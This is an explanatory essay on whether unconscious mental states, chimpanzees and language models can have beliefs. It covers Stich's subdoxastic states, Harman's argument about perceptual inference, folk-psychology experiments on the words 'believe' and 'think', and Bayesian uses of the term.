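# Belief without reasons or consciousness: whether unconscious representations, animal minds and AI models have beliefs

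## The question and the terms it uses

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be true. Someone can believe that a shop is shut without having the matter in mind and without feeling any doubt about it, although "I believe so" can hint at doubt in ordinary English. People mostly explain one another's actions by appealing to beliefs and desires. In an example from Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside.

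Scientists and ordinary speakers apply the word "belief" to visual systems, chimpanzees and, lately, language models. Some philosophers think this stretches the word too far. They hold that a state is a belief only if it can respond to reasons, and some add that its content must be accessible to consciousness or that the subject must endorse it. Others find these conditions too strict because they may exclude states that do most of what beliefs do. Both camps can agree that believing a proposition involves at least taking it to be true, but they disagree about what else belief requires.

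### Three cases

English speakers can tell that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and that the same words in reverse order are not, though both strings are nonsense. The pair comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A speaker usually cannot explain how she knows this. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, the philosopher Stich (1978) thought it plausible that a mechanism in her mind uses stored information about the rules of English grammar, and that she is aware only of the resulting judgment. Does she believe these rules? One reason to say yes is that, on what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* presents as the received view, knowing a language is a matter of knowing its grammar, and most philosophers treat knowing that something is so as a kind of believing. One could avoid this conclusion by calling her knowledge a skill, like knowing how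 to ride a bicycle. Stich found it intuitively obvious that the stored rules are not beliefs, and he coined the term "subdoxastic state" for psychological states that help to cause beliefs without being beliefs.

The next case is whether a chimpanzee that picks the box that rattled believes that the food is in it. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda conflicting evidence about where a reward was. The rattle of food in a shaken box was weak evidence and the sight of the food was strong evidence, as 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* explains. The animals kept their first choice when the evidence for the alternative was weaker and changed it when that evidence was stronger. The researchers describe this as a change in the animals' beliefs about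 where the reward was. But a chimpanzee can't put such a belief into a sentence. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition and took no part in the work, is agnostic about what the animals represent, and they may think mainly in pictures, according to Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*.

The last case is a pattern inside a language model, which is a neural network (a web of simple connected units) that learns to predict the next piece of a text. As the model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can use the activations from true and false sentences to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell the two groups apart. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about truth, or about something that went along with truth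 in the sentences tested. The pattern might still play no part in producing the model's output. The question is whether it is a belief that the sentence is true.

### Belief, judgement, representation and consciousness

Philosophers usually classify belief as a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and its German translation, "Schnee ist weiss", express the same proposition. Believing, hoping and doubting are different attitudes that people can take to the same proposition.

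A standing belief lasts while its owner thinks of other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but rarely has the thought. When the thought comes to him, he makes a judgement, which is a mental event of taking the proposition to be true. People are conscious of no more than a few of their beliefs at a time, so a requirement that beliefs be conscious can only sensibly concern what would happen if people turned their attention to them. Some beliefs may not even be stored. A person who knows that there are eight planets can be said to believe that there are fewer than eleven, or fewer than twelve, because she could work each of these out at once. This reason for attributing a belief does not apply to the stored rule of grammar, because speakers cannot work the rule out from their other beliefs. They are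 not consciously aware of it either. Stich remarks that if they were, writing a grammar would be much easier than it is.

A representation is a state inside a system that has content, so it can be accurate or inaccurate. Carrying information is not enough to make a state a representation. Suppose flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes do too. If the state stood for whatever causes it, it would stand for flies-or-bees and could never be wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use this example to explain why many theories appeal to function. On these theories, evolution or learning gave the state the function of tracking flies, so it is inaccurate when a bee triggers it. But a representation may fall well short of a belief. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards water poor in oxygen. The philosopher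 Fred Dretske counted the magnets as a representational system but denied that the bacteria have beliefs, because they lack a large, integrated set of such systems built up partly by learning.

Philosophers also distinguish states of a person or a whole animal from subpersonal states, which belong to a part or mechanism of a mind. For example, a woman believes that the bus is near, while something in her visual system registers the small difference between the images in her two eyes. It would be odd to say that the woman herself registers this difference, and even odder to ask her why she does.

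"Conscious" has two senses that are easy to confuse in the dispute about belief. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the subject to be in it. A content is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. In ordinary life the two go together. An adult who is asked whether something is so can report her belief and also has a characteristic experience of thinking it. Stich separates the report from the experience with the case of temporary paralysis, in which she cannot answer but would generally still have the experience. The case shows that a test of what a subject can say is not a direct test of what she feels. It does not show experience without access, because paralysis takes away only the outward report.

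### Three kinds of theory

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it that plays the right role in one's mind. The representation must be available as a premise in reasoning and for working out how to get what one wants. For Jerry Fodor it is a sentence in an inner language of thought; for others it is more like a map. On this view the stored rule of grammar has content but probably lacks the role, since the speaker cannot reason from it or plan with it, though a representationalist with a less demanding account of the role could count the rule as a belief. The chimpanzee is a better candidate, because a map-like representation of where the food is would be enough, provided that it combines with the animal's appetite to produce the reach. Whether the activation pattern qualifies is an open and largely empirical question, which depends on what, if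 anything, the model does with it.

Dispositionalists put less weight on what is inside the head. For them, believing that it is raining consists in being disposed to act and react as though it were: to take an umbrella, to say yes if asked, to be surprised by a dry street. An alien who lived among humans as a tax lawyer and football fan would have beliefs about tax and football, whatever his head contained. Many recent versions add private dispositions, such as feeling surprise as well as showing it. The English speaker talks as the rule requires, but she would not assent to a statement of it or be surprised to hear that linguists had got it wrong, so she has very few of the relevant dispositions. The chimpanzee has many of them but lacks the verbal ones. A dispositionalist would say that what counts for the language model is how it responds across many different prompts, not its activation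 pattern. Millière and Buckner report Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein's worry that these responses are too unstable for belief.

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best rationalising interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. Daniel Dennett calls the method the intentional stance. One credits a system with beliefs and desires, predicts that it will act rationally given them, and sees whether this works better than treating it as a physical object or as a device whose parts have functions. The method works for chimpanzees. In a passage that *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) reproduces, Dennett says that "some computers undeniably are intentional systems", so a language model is a plausible candidate, though again the model would have the belief, not the pattern. The stored rule is a weaker candidate, because one makes sense of what a speaker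 says by citing her beliefs about the weather or her listener, and needs the rule only to explain how her speech mechanism works.

Donald Davidson's interpretationism, by contrast, implies that the chimpanzee has no beliefs, because he took interpreting a creature's beliefs and interpreting its language to be one task. A language model does produce sentences to interpret, but that alone would not make it a believer on Davidson's theory, because he also required a believer to have the concept of belief.

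### The strict position as two requirements

Many philosophers in all three camps describe belief by its causal role, meaning what typically produces it, how it interacts with other states and what it leads people to do. Most include some responsiveness to evidence. The strict position treats this responsiveness as necessary rather than just typical, and its stronger form adds a second necessary feature.

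To meet the reasons-responsiveness requirement, an attitude must be able to change rationally in light of evidence. In Helton's version, set out in *The Revisability View of Belief*, the believer's psychology must allow the belief to be revised in response to any available and sufficiently strong evidence against it. A believer can have this capacity and still fail to revise, because strong emotion may mask it, just as thick padding masks the fragility of a glass. How much the requirement excludes depends on what counts as responding. An amoeba that follows chemical signals towards food responds to evidence in some minimal, unreflective sense, while a person who weighs two clues against each other responds reflectively.

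To meet the requirement of conscious endorsement, a subject must be able to bring the content to mind and affirm it as true. A person can be aware of a content without affirming it, as when they have a nagging suspicion but refuse to accept it. Requiring either awareness or affirmation goes beyond requiring reasons-responsiveness. Helton's view leaves open whether the subject notices a revision or makes it voluntarily, and she applies the word "belief" to both endorsed and unendorsed states.

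| State | Can change rationally with evidence | Open to conscious endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| The view that a shop shuts at six, dropped at the sight of a new sign | Yes | Yes |
| An expectation that follows the evidence but that the subject cannot bring to mind | Yes | No |
| A conviction that the subject avows and that no evidence could move | No | Yes |
| An adult's stored rule of grammar | No | No |

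Some of these entries are contestable. A child's grammar does change with what the child hears, so the answer for grammar depends on whether that kind of learning is rational revision. Every real conviction may also be able to respond to evidence, and apparent exceptions, such as some delusions, may be cases of masking. The table shows only that neither requirement entails the other, so an argument for one does not by itself establish the other.

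### Is the dispute about a word?

Suppose two philosophers agree about everything a chimpanzee can do and everything that goes on in its head. If one says it has beliefs and the other says it has something very like them, they may disagree only about how to use the word "belief".

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. He starts with a story by William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting behind it. Once people separate these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

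Chalmers's test is to bar the disputed expression. The parties must try to state, without it, some disagreement that was part of the original one. If they can, and the new disagreement is not itself verbal, the original was about more than the word. If they cannot, it was probably only about the word. Chalmers allows an exception for concepts so basic that the issue cannot be stated in other terms, but he thinks such cases are rare.

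Without using "belief" or near-synonyms such as "thinks that", people can still disagree about whether the chimpanzee treats the rattle as evidence or simply follows the stronger cue, and whether the activation pattern steers what the language model goes on to write. Chalmers also suggests giving each side its own term. Belief-1 could be any state that represents something as being so and guides action accordingly, and belief-2 could be a belief-1 that also meets both strict requirements. A permissive philosopher and a strict one might agree that the chimpanzee has belief-1 and still argue over whether only belief-2 can be irrational. If they agreed about that too, it would be hard to see what disagreement remained.

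Philosophers disagree about how much of the dispute over belief is merely verbal. For Dretske, how rich a creature's representations must be to count as beliefs is a terminological boundary dispute. Helton holds that beliefs, like calcium atoms and Joshua trees, exist whether or not anyone recognises them, so nobody can settle what they are by stipulation. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* cautions that philosophers tend to choose their words carefully, and that anyone who calls one of their debates merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof. The dispute is most likely partly verbal, in which case it helps to ask what could depend on whether a state is called a belief.

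One issue is scientific classification. Stich argued that the line between beliefs and subdoxastic states marks an important psychological difference, which psychologists should not ignore. He may be wrong, but his claim passes Chalmers's test because it can be stated in terms of which states a subject can report and which states combine with which others in inference. A dispute over which use of "belief" would be most useful to psychologists does not pass. It bears on the original question only through what the word should mean, much as in the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet.

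Calling a state a belief may also imply that it is open to epistemic assessment. A person can be unreasonable for believing that her neighbour is a spy, but not because her visual system has misjudged a distance. Philosophers who hold that belief is by nature subject to norms of truth and rationality will think that calling a language model's internal state a belief implies that the state is open to the same kind of criticism. On a more permissive use, the word does not imply this, and someone would have to argue for it separately.

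The choice of word also affects what people expect. People who hear that someone believes a claim expect her to assert it when asked, act on it and draw conclusions from it. They will probably expect the same of a machine, and may also expect it to give the same answer when the question is reworded. If the machine's state supports only some of these expectations, calling it a "belief" will mislead them, even when two people arguing over the word agree on every fact about the machine. Chalmers makes a similar point about "torture": however finely philosophers distinguish senses of the word, whether the community applies it to an act will still make a grave difference to public attitudes.

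## What everyday speech and cognitive psychology call belief

Psychologists and philosophers have found in experiments that people use the word "belief" in ways that don't fit any one definition well. A strict definition, which excludes attitudes that evidence cannot change or that the subject does not endorse, would gain support if ordinary speakers already followed it. Cognitive scientists use the word in further ways, including one on which a belief is a set of probabilities.

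### Thinking and believing

Suppose Jane and Jack both believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane reached her view by researching American politics and uses it to predict markets. Jack holds his because of his political identity, and it shows his friends which side he is on. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, call Jane's belief epistemic, because it mainly serves to represent the world accurately, and Jack's nonepistemic. In three studies with 1,843 US adults, they tested whether ordinary people draw this distinction when the proposition is the same.

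They looked for three signatures of it. People should find it more natural to put a probability on an epistemic belief and to treat a nonepistemic one as all-or-nothing. They should say that Jane decided *whether* to believe that a Republican would win, but that Jack decided *to* believe it. And they should prefer "thinks" for Jane and "believes" for Jack.

Each participant in the first study read one short story. In one, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a humanitarian organisation. Some participants read that Adam rejects the rumour because it does not fit what he knows about John, and that he would accept John's guilt if he saw strong evidence. Others read that Adam rejects it out of loyalty and would have trouble accepting John's guilt even with strong evidence. Other stories replaced loyalty with religious faith, a teacher's moral commitment to her students,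 or a character's sense of identity. People who read the nonepistemic versions showed all three signatures. They were more likely to choose "believes", to reject a probability and to say that the character had decided to believe. They did not rate these characters as significantly more certain, and the differences remained when the researchers adjusted for certainty.

The second study tested the reverse inference. Participants compared two people who agreed on a claim, such as that there is alien life on earth, but worded it differently. For example, one said "I believe" and the other said "I think". Participants judged that the one who said "I think" was more likely to change their mind given contrary evidence. With certainty taken into account, the average rating was about 1.5 points in that direction on a scale from −3 to 3. They also judged that this person cared more about accuracy,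 but by only 0.4 points.

In the third study, participants guessed which of the two had later taken a particular action. Some actions are worthwhile only if the belief is true, such as anonymously giving $1,000 to scientists working on threats from alien life. Others send a signal whether or not the belief is true, such as becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts. Participants associated "I think" more with the first kind of action than with the second. But they generally expected the person who said "I believe" to do both, probably because that person seemed more certain.

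These results count against the view that ordinary speakers reserve "believes" for attitudes that follow the evidence, since readers chose the word more often for the Adam who would resist the evidence. But they had to choose between "believes" and "thinks", so they could not say that he did neither. A philosopher who holds that beliefs must be able to respond to evidence can also reply that the loyal Adam has this ability and that his loyalty keeps him from using it. Vesga and colleagues discuss this reading, on which people recognise one kind of belief and see that motives can distort it. They point to other research in which many participants treated loyalty or moral value as a good reason to believe something, not as a distortion, but they accept that their own studies were not designed to decide the matter. Those studies also covered only what people attribute to human characters, not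 whether human minds contain two kinds of belief or what people would say about a chimpanzee or a mechanism in the visual system.

Vesga and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Heiphetz and colleagues in 2021, that found the difference between the two verbs in talk about religion. In its stories, Kerry refuses aspirin because it has never helped her headaches, while Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer cures illness. Participants chose "thinks" 62% of the time in matter-of-fact stories like Kerry's and "believes" 74% of the time in religious ones like Terry's. The philosopher Levy argues that such differences in wording reflect what someone believes, not a different kind of attitude. That may explain much of everyday speech, in which people mostly use "believe" for gods and "think" for wine. It explains the choice of verbs for Kerry and Terry less well, because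 they believe the same thing about aspirin, unless readers treat the church's teaching as part of what Terry believes.

The second signature, deciding to believe, also conflicts with a standard philosophical view that nobody can believe something just by choosing to. Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2017), in *Choosing and refusing*, report seven experiments on ordinary judgements about this and conclude that the everyday concept of belief allows for voluntary belief. They are more cautious about whether people can in fact believe at will.

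### Belief without endorsement or feeling

Kate has studied hard for a history exam, but she panics at the last question, about when Queen Elizabeth died. She can't recall the date, so she guesses 1603, which is right. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel gave this story to two groups of ordinary readers. In one group, 87% said that Kate knew the date, but in the other, only 37% said that she believed it. These results are hard to reconcile with the usual view that knowing something is a way of believing it.

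Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, recount this experiment and propose an explanation for others like it. They suggest that people use "belief" for two things. To have a *thin* belief is just to represent something as true and store it as information. A *thick* belief also involves something more, such as liking the fact that it is true, avowing it or promoting a cause that makes sense given it. Everyone who thickly believes something also thinly believes it. Thin belief is close to what a permissive philosopher means by "belief". Thick belief overlaps with belief on the stronger strict view, which requires endorsement, but it is broader, because emotion or action can also make a belief thick.

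They tested the idea with short stories. In one, a student called Karen, whose parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe, answers "true" when her physics exam asks whether the earth goes round the sun, though she still holds that it does not. In another, a border collie called Cassie barks four times when someone asks her what two plus two is. Some readers got the original stories and a question about what Karen or Cassie believes. Others got an extra passage in which Karen tells her friends that she cannot deny the evidence, or Cassie barks answers to help other dogs. A third group got the original story but had to say whether Karen or Cassie thinks "at least on some level" that the claim is true.

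| Story and question | Ascribed the belief to Karen | Ascribed the belief to Cassie |
|---|---|---|
| Original story, "believe" | 11% | 48% |
| Endorsement added, "believe" | 61% | 66% |
| Original story, "think", at least on some level | 66% | 70% |

When the researchers asked the same people both questions, 20% said that Karen believed the earth goes round the sun and 52% said that she thought so on some level. The figures for Cassie were 46% and 68%. The milder question raised agreement much less for a lazy student who picked an exam answer at random. Only 28% said he thought on some level that the answer was correct, and 23% said he believed it.

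The evidence for two meanings is weaker than it looks in the table. Buckwalter and colleagues recognise that the extra passage gives readers a reason to say that Karen believes the claim in *any* sense, so they rest their case on the two changes taken together. But in the second change, the phrase "at least on some level" may simply lower the standard for saying yes. In the main experiment, 47% of those who got the milder question about Karen's thinking also said that she knew the earth goes round the sun. When a follow-up asked whether she knew it "at least on some level", 80% said yes. If the phrase can raise agreement that much for "know", it may also explain part of the rise for "think", without two meanings of "belief". The experiments do show that many people will ascribe something like belief to a subject who has not endorsed the claim, when the question is worded to encourage it.

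Kate's case is a closer test of whether a belief must be open to consciousness. Buckwalter and colleagues report that Rose and Schaffer asked a new group whether she still believed the date, explaining that they meant holding the information in her mind even if she could not access it. Roughly 60% of participants said that she both knew the date and believed it. So people can use the word "believe" for information that someone cannot bring to mind at the time, but the result does not show that they normally do, since the question told them to use it that way. Kate will probably remember the date once she has calmed down, whereas an ordinary speaker will never call up her stored rules of grammar.

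People also ascribe beliefs that do not govern most of what someone does. Rose et al. (2017), in *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, gave 5,788 people in 22 countries a story about Don, whose brain injury leaves him with the delusion that an impostor has replaced his wife. In one version his behaviour fits the delusion and in the other it does not. People still said he believed it when his behaviour did not fit. Since delusions tend to resist evidence, ordinary speakers again do not seem to require much responsiveness to evidence. Even if masking explains the resistance, nothing suggests that participants checked for a hidden capacity to revise.

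In one experiment, participants read about a human or a robot with either a human brain or a computer processor, then said whether it believed that two plus two is four and whether it felt pain. Their answers about belief did not differ significantly between the four cases, but they ascribed pain more readily to the human with a human brain than to any of the others. The experiment had only about two dozen participants per case, so it could have missed a modest difference for belief. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that people tie belief to feeling as closely as they tie pain to feeling.

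Newer studies examine how people see language models, though mostly in terms of broader mental capacities. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming had 410 people rate such systems, and distinguished "experience", which includes emotions and consciousness, from "intelligence", which includes reasoning and planning. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), earlier work suggests that people see less experience than agency in AI systems, and in one survey 10% of people believed that ChatGPT was sentient. But in the eleven experiments in *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), a University of British Columbia dissertation, people often attributed both. Someone who credits a chatbot with reasoning but not feelings might naturally say that it believes things without being conscious of them. This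 is an inference from her ratings, though, because reasoning and belief are not the same.

Answers about machines are also hard to interpret, because a person who says that a robot believes the door is locked may mean only that this is a useful way to predict what it will do. Someone could tick "yes" for the robot with the processor without thinking it has anything like her own beliefs. For this reason, Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, urges researchers to study whether people think a robot's mental states are *real*, as well as whether they attribute them.

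### Two uses in cognitive science

Psychologists use "belief" to explain why a patient feels better after taking a sugar pill she thinks is medicine, and to describe what changes when a student learns something. In their 2021 survey, *The Science of Belief*, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum treat beliefs as psychological states that people form, store and change, and that research can therefore investigate. They defend the view that people automatically believe whatever they understand, before considering whether to endorse it, and reject it, if at all, only in a separate step. They also argue that the mind keeps beliefs in separate stores, so a person can hold two conflicting beliefs without noticing. On their account, people mostly revise their beliefs in response to evidence but protect the ones that matter most to them.

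None of this requires a belief to be conscious or endorsed. Evidence does have a large role, although a strict philosopher would ask whether the protected beliefs *could* change or merely seldom do. Vesga and colleagues suggest another explanation for some of the conflicts. In research they mention, one participant said "I believe we were created by a God" and another, a biologist, said "I think" human origins lie in evolution. If one person held both views, they might be attitudes of different kinds, and her epistemic beliefs might be consistent with one another.

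Bayesian models of the brain use "belief" in a more technical sense. In these models, the brain has to work out what is in the world from ambiguous signals, and a belief is a probability distribution, a set of numbers adding up to one that shows how likely each hypothesis is. The models are named after Bayes' rule, which gives the new probabilities when a signal arrives.

Take a round patch of shading that could be a bump or a dent. Suppose that, before the signal arrives, the visual system gives a bump a probability of 0.6 and a dent 0.4. Light usually comes from above, which makes the top of a bump bright and the top of a dent dark. So suppose that a bump looks bright at the top 80% of the time, and a dent only 20% of the time. The patch turns out to be bright at the top. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of this signal on that hypothesis:

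- Bump: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- Dent: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

Dividing each result by their total, 0.56, gives a probability of about 0.86 for a bump and about 0.14 for a dent. These probabilities are the system's new "belief". The viewer sees a bump, but she doesn't have to be aware of either number or have ever thought about where light comes from.

One can reply that "belief" is a technical term here, like "work" in physics, where someone holding a heavy suitcase still does no work. The distribution gives a probability of 0.14 that the patch is a dent, but belief in the everyday sense would require someone to take it to be true that the patch is a dent, and nobody does. Counting any sufficiently high probability as a belief leads to a problem. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, and someone who believed of each ticket that it will lose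 would have to conclude that no ticket will win. A Bayesian model can avoid this conclusion by keeping the probabilities as they are.

The reply is right that the word alone proves nothing, since a neuroscientist can write that the visual system "believes" the patch is a bump without taking a side in the philosophers' dispute. But the two uses have something in common. People hold ordinary beliefs with more or less confidence, and some of Vesga and colleagues' participants found it natural to put a probability on them. The visual system may also treat the patch as a bump, for instance in guiding the viewer's hand. A permissive philosopher could call this state of the visual system a belief, but she would need evidence that the state exists, because a Bayesian model can predict what people see even if nothing in their heads stores the probabilities.

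### What usage can settle

The experiments make it hard to claim that English speakers misuse the word "belief" whenever they apply it to something the subject does not endorse or would maintain against contrary evidence. A philosopher who says belief requires endorsement or responsiveness to evidence may still be right about the attitude that matters most for knowledge or criticism. She could also appeal to the purpose of the concept, as Carolina Flores does, and to that extent treat some everyday uses of the word as loose.

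People may also call a state a belief for reasons that have little to do with the state itself. *A Knobe Effect for Belief Ascriptions* reports that participants were more likely to ascribe belief to someone whose action had a bad side effect than to someone whose action had a good one. If they ascribe more belief because they want to blame, their ascriptions are poor evidence of the agent's mental state.

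A shared word also doesn't show that the things it names are all of one kind. Jewellers correctly call two different minerals jade. In *Belief and Cognitive Science* (2021), Moore argues that cognitive science should use the concept of belief, but accepts that new evidence may lead scientists to refine it and even split it up. *The Belief Illusion* (2015) goes further and reconsiders the case for eliminativism, the view that the everyday concept of belief picks out nothing real. It compares common sense about the mind with common sense about heredity, according to which a blond parent and a brown-haired parent should have a child with hair of an in-between colour.

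Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, have criteria for when an animal has a belief, and these may not match what readers said about Cassie. English speakers can say that Cassie believes two plus two is four. To learn whether her state is the same kind of state as a child's belief about the sum, researchers would have to find out what else she can do with it, such as whether she can use it to share out biscuits or would stop barking four times if she saw that four was wrong.

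## Stored information in perception and language

One way to tell whether a state is a belief is to look at what its owner can do with it. Stich applied this test to subdoxastic states in 1978, using one example from language and two from vision.

### Grammar, depth and pupils

Stich's first case was the stored rule of grammar. After seeing a few examples of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, untrained speakers can sort new ones very consistently. Stich suspected that people do not store grammar as a set of rules, but he assumed that they do because this gave him a simple example.

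His next case came from experiments by Béla Julesz on depth. Julesz filled a grid of 100 by 100 cells with black and white dots at random, so that the pattern gave no clue to depth. When both eyes saw identical copies, the pattern looked flat. When Julesz moved a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to float in front of the rest or sink behind it, depending on whether he moved it towards the viewer's nose or ear. Only the difference between the two eyes' images, called binocular disparity, could have produced this effect. So something in the visual system must measure the disparity, although the viewer knows only that some dots look nearer than others.

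The last case involved two photographs of a young woman, identical except that the psychologist Eckhard Hess had enlarged the pupils in one. Men regularly found her more attractive in that photograph but could not say why, and most could not point to any difference between the two. Some state in each man presumably registered pupil size and influenced his opinion.

### Access and integration

According to Stich, these states lack two marks of belief, one of which is access to consciousness. Stich allowed for beliefs that some mechanism keeps out of consciousness, as psychoanalysts suppose, but he thought people would be much more reluctant to accept beliefs that by their nature could never become conscious. No amount of attention will make a viewer aware of the disparity between her retinal images.

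The pupils are a harder case, because some of Hess's men might have noticed the difference if he had asked them to compare the eyes. In this respect the state resembles an ordinary belief that a person isn't currently thinking about. Stich replied that asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief she already had, while asking a man about the pupils makes him form a new belief, perhaps with the help of the existing state. He distinguished the two cases by his other mark of belief, inferential integration.

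Almost any belief can help someone reach almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. A man who believes that the retouched photograph shows larger pupils and larger earlobes may conclude that several features are larger. One of Hess's men who believed only that the earlobes were larger would probably not conclude this, even though something in him had registered the larger pupils.

Stich's best-known example of this concerns Noam Chomsky. Let *r* be a rule of English grammar, and suppose that someone has come to believe that if *r* is correct, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Compare two ways in which *r* might be in her head:

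- She believes *r*, perhaps because she is a linguist and has worked it out. She is then likely to conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken.
- Her language system stores *r*, as it does in every speaker, but she does not believe it. She then draws no conclusion about Chomsky.

The content is the same in both cases. The stored rule also does a good deal of work, since it helps her to understand speech and to judge sentences. But it does not combine with her opinions about linguists. (Declan Smithies has since varied the example to separate integration from access.)

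The isolation also holds in the other direction. Someone could come to believe that a dot falls slightly nearer the nose on her left retina than on her right because an instrument showed it or a person she trusts told her, but neither would put her visual system into the state that registers such a displacement. Stich claimed that the routes between such states and beliefs are few and specialised, not that there are none, since a disparity does lead to a belief about which dots look nearer.

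### Harman's argument that the retina supplies beliefs

Gilbert Harman, in his book *Thought* (1973), gave an argument that would erase this boundary. People judge how far away things are from cues such as which surfaces overlap and how the texture of the ground becomes finer with distance. Harman found it natural to call this inference, just as it is natural to say that a computer infers a result. As Stich reconstructs it, the argument runs:

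1. Perception involves inference all the way down to the stimulation of the retina.
2. Inference relates only beliefs to one another.
3. So retinal stimulations are beliefs, and so are the states between them and the final judgement.

Stich largely accepted the first premise, although he thought it depended on whether the processes in perception are similar enough to reasoning from one belief to another, not on what people find it natural to say. He considered this an empirical question and thought the processes might well be similar enough. He therefore rejected the second premise, arguing that if psychologists find inference deep inside the visual system, they have found that inference can relate states other than beliefs.

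Harman's conclusion also made it hard for him to say what someone with a stimulated retina believes. She does not believe that her retina is being stimulated in a certain way, since she may never have heard of retinas. Harman replied that the stimulations are not *about* anything in the retina, and represent things in a form that may be impossible to put into words. Stich thought this reply conceded his point. Any sentence proposed as the content would sound wrong after "she believes that", because she could not report that content and could hardly reason with it. If the state is not a belief, we can say in ordinary words what it represents without saying that she believes it.

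Stich admitted that his disagreement with Harman sounds like a mere quarrel over which principle to keep and which word to broaden. But he replied that if Harman's usage won, psychologists would have to invent a new word for the states that people can report and reason with freely, because these would still differ from the rest. His argument works only if access and integration do pick out a real group of states. He noticed that the two seem to go together and had a hunch that this was no accident, but he did not explain why they would.

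### Whether unconscious inference is inference

Others have denied Harman's first premise. The idea behind it goes back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz, who wrote in 1867 that the visual system arrives at the causes of its sensations by something like unconscious inference. Emmert's law shows how such an explanation works. According to this law, how large a thing looks is proportional to how far away it looks multiplied by the angle it covers at the eye:

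perceived size ∝ perceived distance × visual angle

In the Ponzo illusion, two bars of equal length lie across a drawing of a railway track that narrows into the distance, and both cover the same visual angle. If the track makes the upper bar look 1.2 times as far away as the lower one, then by Emmert's law it should also look 1.2 times as long, and people do see it as longer. On the unconscious-inference theory, the visual system has this law and values for each bar's visual angle and apparent distance, and infers the bar's size from them. Many theorists who speak of Bayesian "beliefs" in the brain explain perception in a similar way, but with probabilities.

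Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, argue that nothing in the visual system literally makes this inference. They start from the view, held by many philosophers, that a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of this. Without a condition like this, inferring is hard to distinguish from merely associating one thought with another. But the viewer does not take facts about visual angle to support anything. If someone does, it must be another thinker inside her, which philosophers call a homunculus.

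Ludwig and Munroe then give reasons for doubting that she contains such a thinker. An inner thinker would need goals as well as belief-like states, and we have no more reason to attribute goals to a part of the visual system than to the heart or lungs. It would also need the concepts in its premises. Someone who has the concept of a product can multiply prices as well as distances, but whatever applies Emmert's law in vision cannot multiply prices. Finally, if an inner thinker explains how a person perceives, something must explain how the inner thinker thinks. Appealing to another thinker starts a regress. If a mechanism that does no thinking can explain it, Ludwig and Munroe ask why such a mechanism could not also explain the person's perception directly.

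In their view, perceptual processes are only built *as though* they were reasoning. The steps from the eye's signals to an experience of size can be matched to the steps of a calculation, and the match helps scientists predict illusions. But no state in between has to represent anything. If this is right, the state that tracks disparity in Julesz's experiment is not a belief because it has no content to believe, which is a much simpler reason than Stich's.

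Their last argument seems too quick. Engineers can explain everything a pocket calculator does by its circuits, but it is still informative, and apparently true, to say that it adds. A defender of unconscious inference can also reject the demanding definition. She might call any change from one contentful state to another an inference if it is sensitive to how well one content supports the other. Parts of the visual system could meet this definition without containing an inner thinker. The dispute about the word "inference" then looks much like the one about "belief", and a good way to deal with it is Stich's approach of finding out how similar the processes are. On the function-based theories of representation, the disparity state may have content after all, since tracking disparity is plausibly its function.

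### Concepts as a third mark

Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, points out that integration, one of Stich's two marks of belief, is a matter of degree, since subdoxastic states combine with a narrower range of other states than beliefs do. People who use integration as a mark of belief therefore need a threshold, and they usually suppose that the states below it are also the ones closed to consciousness. Malmgren thinks that some states are closed to consciousness but still significantly integrated with a person's attitudes. If so, Stich's two marks do not always go together.

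Skidelsky (2007), in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, examines an attempt by the philosopher Martin Davies to find a better basis for the boundary. Davies doubted that access alone could mark it, partly because ordinary reasoning also depends on things people cannot put into words. Someone may reason correctly from "if it is Sunday, the bank is shut" and "it is Sunday" to "the bank is shut", and give the premises as her reasons, yet be unable to state the general rule she followed. It would be strange to put this rule in the same class as binocular disparity. Skidelsky replies that a defender of Stich can apply the access criterion only to states, not to the processes that act on them.

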